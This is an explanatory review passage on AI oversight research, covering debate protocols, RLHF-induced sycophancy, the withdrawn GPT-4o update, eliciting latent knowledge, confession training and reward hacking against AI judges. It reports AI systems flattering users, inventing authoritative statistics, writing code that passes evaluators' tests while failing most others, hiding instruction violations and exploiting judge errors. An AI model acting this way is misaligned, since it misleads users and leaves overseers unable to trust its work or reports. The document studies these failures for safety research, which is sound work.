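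Christiano's rule came from experiments with people. *Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The debaters argued about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges without the relevant expertise to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes per debate. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. Under new rules, each debater supported a position with two to four short claims, and each round went deeper into one disputed objection. Dishonest debaters then began to exploit vague wording, deciding what they had meant only after a challenge. The researchers responded with cross-examination, in which a debater can question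 a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which doesn't know which meaning will later be convenient.

Demski worried that a debate might end before it exposed a circular argument or reached the flaw in a long chain of reasons. Christiano replied that a judge in the last round should accept only what is self-evident and carry any doubt back to the original claim, so a circular argument would leave that claim in doubt. Demski also suggested stopping the debate at random, because debaters who know when it will end could save indefensible claims for last. Christiano thought debate wouldn't work with random stopping, presumably because his rule for unchallenged claims depends on the number of rounds left.

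Their deeper disagreement was about how much to expect from debate. Christiano mostly cares about conclusions whose full support is too large for any person to read. Demski thought his objections could be met if debate weren't expected to handle such conclusions. Christiano called it an open question what a judge should infer when two conflicting answers could both survive a debate of a given length. Another participant, Vanessa Kosoy, defended honest verdicts for yes-or-no questions where each debater is assigned a side. Demski agreed that this would greatly reduce the problem, because the judge would have no reason to trust either debater in advance. In a later essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski was still unsure about the more ambitious version of debate and proposed payoffs in which one debater's gain need not be the other's loss.

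### Arguments too tangled to refute

The list example works because Bob can add, so he knows which half is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report that dishonest debaters could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no fix for it.

Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. Alice says that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. Bob has to pick one to challenge, and Alice then divides that range into ten smaller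 ones. If only one claim in each set is false and Bob guesses at random, he will pick the false claim in six rounds in a row about once in a million debates. Under Christiano's rule, Alice wins all the others.

One solution is to make debaters write out the entire argument in steps that a human can judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that an honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of computation. But much of the appeal of debate was that nobody would have to write out the entire argument.

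### Paying for errors in the estimates

Prover-estimator debate, described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, states an answer and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true, not find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, claims that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. A human judge answers a question only in the last round.

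Leaving out a small opening payment for agreeing with Bob's first estimate, Alice's average reward in each round is

weight × call × (probability implied by Bob's new estimates − Bob's earlier probability)

Alice's call is +1 if she said that Bob's earlier probability was too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. Her reward is the call times the change in the probability times the round's weight, and Bob's reward is the same amount with the opposite sign. Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 0.6, and his estimates for its subclaims now imply 0.9. Alice gains 0.3 times the weight for having said "too low" and would have lost as much for "too high". In the last round, the judge's answer, 1 or 0, replaces Bob's new estimates. The weights increase each round, so if Bob starts with false estimates and later switches to true ones, he loses more from the switch than he gained from the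 false estimates.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the original claim no chance. These estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from comparing them. If Alice picks a subclaim to pursue, it is probably true, and Alice gains little because Bob's estimate of 0.9 is off by only 0.1.

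However, Bob can give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. Bob is then completely wrong about the original claim but only 0.1 off on each subclaim, so an honest Alice can point only to small errors. To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false. Suppose instead that the claim is that most studies of a drug support it, and two thirds of them do. Removing the majority takes errors in one sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supportive ones, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

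The main theorem has two parts. First, if Alice can correctly answer every subclaim and the argument is stable, answering honestly earns Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, honest or not, Bob has a strategy that limits Alice's average reward to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions Alice answers correctly, plus a small error. The second part doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument may make the method useless for a question, but it doesn't let a dishonest Alice win on average.

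With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest Alice gets 1/4,096, and an Alice who is right on 80% of questions gets at most 0.8/4,096 plus the error. The error has to be tiny, so Bob needs more computation. The bound on that computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. With ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so in practice Alice must use only a few. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that requires the correct answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find such a Bob in some other way.

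The first version of the proof mistakenly defined stability by the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. The corrected version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and joined the paper as authors.

Stability is a serious restriction. In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's simplified account of the method, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. The stability requirement rules out any argument that needs every step to be right, such as a long proof. Barnes would prefer a method that rejects such arguments only when the debaters couldn't quickly find a flaw if there were one. Irving agreed. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when there are enough independent pieces of evidence, but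 someone still has to judge whether the evidence is independent.

### Refinements in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method with stronger guarantees. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on the subclaims, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

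Suppose Alice falsely says that most papers support a claim, and counts two thirds of them as supportive. She must have miscounted at least a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob picks one of the supposedly supportive papers at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a false subclaim. If Alice counts only 50 of 99 papers as supportive, one mistake could reverse the result, and Bob can reject the argument as too delicate. If Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ in each round, he follows a lie through d rounds with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, and 300 repeated debates would all miss the lie less than 1% of the time. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything through three rounds would take about 970,000 human judgments.

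Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, on every question and not just on average. They also prove that no method that uses people only to answer questions can need substantially fewer human judgments. This helps explain why the list of numbers was such a favourable example. A total is right only if both halves are, so ρ is 2 at every split, and if Bob couldn't add, he would do no better than having the judge check every pair. Christiano's rule works there because Bob already knows where the mistake is.

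Debate also assumes that one debater argues for the correct answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) drops this assumption for calculations whose result stays the same when a small share of the answers they use are wrong, though the checker then has to do much more work. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces that work by restoring the AI to a saved state before each question, so that it cannot tailor its answers to the checker's earlier questions. This resembles the cross-examination of earlier copies in the OpenAI experiments. In a test with an image classifier in place of the human judge, the checker typically put about 76 questions to the classifier, while the largest calculation used 67 million of the classifier's answers.

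None of these methods corrects the human answers that the debate ultimately relies on. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she could steer the debate to a question that people get wrong, and Bob would lose either by contradicting people's answer or by being inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias can defeat the method. He was particularly concerned about using it to check AI systems' safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

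## Language models trained on human approval

Biased human answers are a bigger problem in ordinary chatbot training than in debate, because no opponent argues against the answer people like. The best-studied result of training on people's ratings is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they believe or like even when it is inaccurate.

### From ratings to rewards

A chatbot starts as a model that predicts the next word in a very large collection of text. Its developers then train it to imitate good replies to requests, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. After that, they usually train it further using people's ratings of its replies, a stage called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

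*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. A crowdworker reads several replies to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which reply people will pick. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. People supply only the original choices because they could never rate every reply in a long training run.

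In the standard version, the predicted chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and 60% of raters prefer a reply that agrees to one that corrects the user. The agreeable reply's score will be about 0.4 higher. Developers usually also penalise the chatbot for drifting from its starting point. If it began by agreeing half the time and the penalty has weight β, the best policy is to agree with odds of e^(0.4/β) to 1. With β at 1, the chatbot agrees 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer the agreeable reply. With β at 0.1, it agrees 98% of the time, so a mild preference among raters can become near-constant agreement.

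*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards: whether the answer is correct, what a person with limited time thinks of it, and the score from a reward model that imitates that person's judgment. Training uses only the third. Raters usually say which reply they prefer, so a pleasant tone or agreement can count alongside correctness. Even raters who care only about correctness have to guess when the subject is difficult. In the toll bridge formula, a pleasant tone is part of the answer's value to the judge, and a wrong guess is part of the judge's error. The reward model learns both because its training data contain the raters' choices but not their reasons.

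### Agreeable replies and convincing mistakes

Sharma and colleagues studied what raters reward, using 15,000 pairs of replies from a public set of ratings that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model used these comparisons to predict which reply the human rater preferred. The model was right on 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

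"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" uses prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a convincing reply that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply scored higher 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of agreeable reply and explained correction. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

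This was a demanding test, because each agreeable reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. However, the crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else's mistake, so the agreeable replies didn't flatter them, and they had no internet access. When they chose an agreeable reply, they had probably just found it convincing, so raters can reward sycophancy even when they want the truth.

Sharma and colleagues tried adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation shown to the reward model. This made its choices less sycophantic, but it still did much worse than an ideal judge that always picks a truthful reply when there is one.

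Wen and colleagues studied how training a model on human approval affects its evaluators. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They recruited 35 people to judge the arguments, with three minutes per argument, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators saw work from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments.

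| Task and reward used in training | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved of the models' work 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, people choosing between two answers were right less than half the time after training.

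The trained model invented statistics that sounded authoritative and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its mistake was easier to spot.

The programming result is slightly less direct than the others because Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model for programs. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, after finding that the students typically wrote two or three simple tests. This reward agreed with human verdicts nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with each other. Both models were also small by today's standards, and evaluators with more time might have done better.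 But when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the reward caused the trouble.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

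OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

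A change in weights can have this effect even if every signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. With 35% of the weight on thumbs, the candid reply scores 0.755 and the flattering one 0.705. With 45%, the candid reply scores 0.685 and the flattering one 0.735. These numbers are invented, but they show how a few modest adjustments could make the flattering reply score higher.

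OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

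The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether people liked the replies, as did the new reward signal. A model that had learned to please people too much would do well on both. Only the expert testers, who judged the model by a different standard, gave a warning.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try some models early. Behaviour problems could now block a release even when user trials looked good.

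These measures mostly concern the decision to release a model. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which is closer to the cause. The statement also promised to refine OpenAI's training techniques to steer models away from sycophancy.

### Sycophancy in 2026

More recent studies try to separate sycophancy from justified agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only *inappropriate agreement*, where the model validates a claim that it should have corrected or qualified. They sent 3,298 messages to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some models therefore largely avoided sycophancy, but because the messages were designed to provoke it,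 these rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, made every model agree inappropriately more often. The average increase was 7 percentage points, with 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Models also agreed inappropriately about twice as often with users who seemed closed to disagreement, and those users may be the least likely to check elsewhere.

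*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions where either option is defensible, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow. It asked each question about both options so that a model's own preference would cancel out. When the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" instead of "Is Luna the better choice?", older models tended to agree more and newer ones agreed less. Agreement rose by 4 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and fell by 28 for GPT-6.1-Sol.

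This apparent progress depends on the wording. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement by 27 points on average. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement was 24 points higher than for the neutral question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less than at baseline with "right?" and 14 points more with "maybe?". A model that was wary of users fishing for agreement should have resisted all three phrasings. Parikh can't tell why the newer models differ, but warns that if developers trained them on requests with phrasing similar to "right?", a test with that phrasing would make the problem look solved when it wasn't.

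Companies' own measurements also show improvement. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising. A judge who penalised all agreement would presumably get more such replies.

### Whether the raters are to blame

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that raters like agreement and RLHF teaches models to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak evidence that raters like agreement in three large sets of human ratings. In Anthropic's data, the reply people picked was more agreeable than the one they rejected in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, a set with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

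When users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable reply won by 23.4 percentage points. In the Community Alignment dataset, the more agreeable reply to the same kind of claim lost by 2.3 points. So the reward depends a good deal on who rates the replies and what they are asked to consider.

The second half of the explanation has problems too. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

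Different types of sycophancy may arise at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Every model was already swayed by a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", before its developers had trained it to be an assistant. But dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent at that stage and present in every later version.

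These results weaken the case that raters cause sycophancy, but they don't rule it out. Raters could help sycophancy persist even if it began before RLHF. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and pointed out that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out. Supervised fine-tuning also involves human judgment, since somebody has to choose which replies the model should imitate. Wen and colleagues compared the same models before and after RLHF, so their findings don't depend on where sycophancy starts.

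### Answering the question or predicting the rater

A model can also adapt to a judge without further training. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first asked four models 300 moral and other contested questions, repeating and rewording each one. They kept the 145 that every model answered consistently and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. Before a debate, they told the model about a judge who would probably disagree with it and asked which side it wanted to defend.

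The debating models often switched to the judge's side when they were given a description of the judge, but otherwise rarely abandoned their original answer. The described judge was fictional, and the model that decided the debates had instructions to be objective. Debaters were more persuasive to that model when they argued for their original answer than when they switched to suit the described judge.

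The study shows that models can use a description of a judge to work out what that judge would like to hear. A model with this ability can get good ratings by working out the true answer and giving it, or by working out what the rater would say and giving that. The study doesn't show models lying about facts, because its questions have no agreed answers and switching sides is reasonable when the task is to persuade.

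Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu made this the central problem of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report about getting AI systems to tell people what the systems know. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens. If someone then asks whether the diamond is still there, an AI that answers the question will say no, but one that predicts what a person watching the camera would conclude will say yes.

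Now suppose developers train an AI on 1,000 questions and reward it for matching the raters, who are right about 950 of them. An AI that always gives the true answer earns 950 points, and one that predicts the raters earns 1,000. The developers could throw out the 50 mistakes if they knew which they were. On the remaining questions the two strategies produce the same answers and earn the same reward, so the reward gives training no reason to favour the truthful one. They differ only where the raters would be wrong, and there the developers have no reliable answers to train on or test against. (Some payment rules, such as the Bayesian truth serum, try to reward truthful answers without knowing the truth.)

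With better raters, telling the truth and predicting what raters will approve lead to different answers less often, but a model that predicts raters will just predict the better ones. Which strategy it learns may then depend on which is easier. Telling the truth could be easier because it doesn't require a detailed picture of human mistakes. But if an AI represents the world very differently from the way we do, imitating a person could be easier than translating that representation into human terms. Christiano and colleagues considered several ideas, including favouring simpler or faster models, but for each they could still describe a case in which the model learned the wrong strategy.

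Asking today's models questions whose answers people already know can sometimes show whether they are giving the correct answer or the one the user wants. Sharma and colleagues took 15 famous poems whose authors the models could name. When a user attributed a poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis, the models frequently went along with the error, which lack of knowledge can't explain. Yao and colleagues found something similar when users objected to a correct answer and named another. Most of the models trained as assistants gave up answers to which they had assigned high probability about as often as answers they had barely preferred. If they were treating the objection as evidence, they should have kept the high-probability answers more often.

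Such tests work only when the tester knows the answer. For other questions, researchers would like to use a model's internal activity to determine whether its answer is correct. Wen and colleagues tried this with a method similar to one that had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On the model trained with RLHF, the method did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the model's internal activity often contained no sign that its program was wrong. Training on approval can make a model more convincing without improving its ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

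### Rewarding a separate confession

A model that knows it has done something wrong might admit it if doing so doesn't lower its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early version of this idea. After giving its answer, the model writes a report, called a *confession*, on whether it followed its instructions. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession's score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer.

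Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, in a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), compare the confession, a model's report about its task, to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in. Unlike a human informant, the model is rewarded for doing so and keeps whatever it gained from misbehaving. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers added confessions to GPT-5's normal training. About a quarter of the time, they trained the model on its confession instead of on the task.

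A model has more reason to confess to cheating if the reward for confessing is separate from the reward for the task. Suppose a model cheats and gets 1 point for the task. An honest confession earns another point, and a false denial earns 0.5 on average because it fools the judge half the time. Confessing then brings 2 points in total, and denying brings 1.5. If confessing meant giving up the point for the task, it would bring only 1, and the model would earn more by denying it had cheated.

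Confessions let people find out about cheating, but by the same arithmetic they don't discourage it. If an honest attempt at the task earns 0.6 and a truthful report on it earns 1, the total is 1.6, which is less than the 2 points for cheating and confessing.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI found that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it failed to confess a larger share of its violations. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have hidden about a fifth of its violations. OpenAI also describes the improvement from confession training as modest, which suggests that the model was already fairly willing to admit misbehaviour when asked.

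The method still relies on a judge, who now has to decide whether a confession is honest. If false denials always fooled the judge, they would earn as much as honest confessions, and a model that had learned to predict judges would write whatever report the judge was likely to believe. Barak and colleagues argue only that this reward is harder to exploit than the usual one. That seems plausible when the model has broken an explicit instruction, because the judge can compare the confession with what the model did. It is less plausible when the model has answered a hard question incorrectly, because the judge may not know the answer is wrong. The model may not know either, in which case even an honest confession will leave the mistake out.

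## Language models trained against an AI judge

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). It works like RLHF, except that a judge model replaces the reward model trained on people's choices. The judge is usually *frozen*, meaning it isn't updated during training, while the model being trained gets thousands of chances to learn which answers the judge accepts.

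The judges in this section make mistakes but have no stake in the answer, so in the toll bridge formula the value to the judge is zero and only the judge's error remains. That error includes any bias toward long or confident answers, because the bias leads the judge to mistake wrong answers for right ones.

### How reward and quality come apart

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured how far a model can optimise against an imperfect judge before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats the scores of one large reward model as the truth instead. The imperfect judges are smaller reward models trained on the large model's choices.

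The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n* selection, where a model writes n answers and the judge keeps the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. To put the two on one scale, Gao and colleagues use the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the answers have drifted from those of the original model. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals

ln n − (n − 1)/n

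so picking the best of 10 answers gives a divergence of 1.4, and picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

Let d be the square root of the divergence, and let R be the average true score, counted from the original model's average. The results closely followed two formulas:

best-of-n selection: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α describes how quickly true quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement wears off. This β is not the weight of the drift penalty in chatbot training. Both constants depend on the method and the judge. Larger judges and judges trained on more data allowed higher true scores.

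For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. The true score there is 1.0. With the same constants, picking the best of 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives a true score of 0.66, even though the judge's score is higher. Under reinforcement learning, R peaks where ln d = α/β − 1.

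One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The small judge picked "A sponge" as the best of 10 answers. Out of 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90 and the large judge scored at −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the large judge also preferred to the sponge. The large judge, whose scores the experiment treated as the truth, was therefore fallible too, and the curves don't show its mistakes about what people want.

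Computer programs allow a cleaner test because one can run them. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) used 60 small puzzles in which a program has to turn eight inputs into the right outputs. A program's true score is the share it gets right. They compared two ways of choosing among random programs. One ran every program, and the other used a learned judge that based its scores only on a program's length and the instructions it contained.

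A random program scored 0.08 on average. Choosing among 2,048 programs by running them raised the score to 0.83. When the learned judge chose instead, the true score peaked at around 512 programs and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the judge's estimated score for its chosen programs kept rising.

A collapse like this isn't inevitable. In a larger version with about ten billion possible programs, a similarly crude judge levelled off at about 0.19, and a better one was still improving at 4,096 candidates. Reddy and Karmakar also had two Claude models judge Python code without running it. The weaker judge's choices were 84% as good as a perfect judge's with two candidates, and 73% as good with 32. The stronger judge fell from 86% to 82%, which could be due to chance.

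The programs did not have to be deceptive for this to happen, and ordinary variation among many programs was a bigger problem for the judge than attempts to deceive it. Among 32 ordinary attempts at a problem, the weaker judge scored the most overrated one 0.53 too high on average. When Reddy and Karmakar instead asked a model to write subtly wrong code, most of the code was correct.

### Why the largest errors matter most

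Whether true quality keeps rising depends heavily on the judge's rarest and largest mistakes. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus an unrelated error, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. For an answer with score s, the expected quality is

s × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores s has an expected quality of s/2. An answer that scores 8 has an expected quality of 4, so half of the gain is real. If both standard deviations are 1, a quality of 4 with an error of 4 is about nine million times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 8, because extreme values of a normal distribution are so rare. With errors like these, more optimisation always raises expected quality, so Gao and colleagues conclude that their falling curves need another explanation. They mostly attribute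 the fall to answers unlike any in the judge's training data.

A judge that is almost always right can still be useless for finding the very best answers. Suppose it scores answers perfectly, except that it gives one in a million of them 10 points too many. Among answers that score above 4, about 97% are really that good, and the average quality is about 4.1. Among answers that score above 6, only about one in a thousand is really that good. The rest are ordinary answers that the judge overrated, so the average quality of the whole group is about 0.006, practically the same as picking at random.

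In this example, no error is larger than 10, so a threshold far above 10 would start to select for quality again. *Heavy-tailed* errors have no such limit, and the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the real share of the gain vanishes as the required score rises, and the expected quality of the answers that reach that score falls back to the average of all answers.

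Kwa and colleagues also show why the usual penalty on KL divergence from the original model can fail to limit such errors. Suppose the original model has a one in 100 million chance of writing an answer that the judge mistakenly scores at 10,000. Raising that chance to one in 1,000 adds about 10 to the average reward, but the divergence is only about 0.01, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. The trained model can therefore get a huge reward without giving better answers, while behaving almost exactly like the original.

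This seems to be more a warning about future judges than a description of present ones. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for answers that the larger model overrated. Giving the best of these in 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13.

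The assumption that errors are independent of quality is also doubtful. In their 2023 essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa expect more complicated plans to be more consequential and harder to evaluate. They note that selecting by score can't do worse than chance if the error is independent of quality. If the error isn't independent, selection can do worse than chance even when the judge's errors average out to zero.

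Capping the reward prevents enormous errors. Many AI judges have such a cap because they only say whether an answer is correct. However, a capped judge can still end up accepting nearly every wrong answer it sees. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on school maths problems, with rewards between 0 and 1 from judges that didn't see the correct answers. The smaller model, with half a billion parameters, gave these results on new problems after 150 steps:

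| Judge | Correct answers, before → after | Answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

Rewarding this model for matching the known answers didn't clearly improve it either, so the flat result with the largest judge may be weak evidence about that judge. The model got worse with the other three judges, which is harder to attribute to the model itself. The larger model's accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points when it was rewarded for matching the known answers, but it didn't clearly improve with any judge.

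The accepted mistakes could be very simple. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

### DeepMind's debate experiment

Debate is supposed to help with mistakes like that, because a second model can point out the bad sum. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the main test of debate in training. They used competition problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Each problem had a known answer, which they used to measure accuracy but not to calculate the reward.

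The model in training was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the run. Kenton and colleagues chose this arrangement because they expect developers to use each generation of AI to judge the next.

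In the version without debate, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In the debate version, Bob writes a short critique of her solution before the judge decides. Alice and Bob are the same model with different prompts, and training improves it in both roles. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward r is the share of votes she gets, and Bob receives 1 − r, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In a third version, Alice gets 1 for matching the known answer and 0 otherwise, which shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

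Besides reward and accuracy, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge could tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their measure is the *Matthews correlation coefficient*:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

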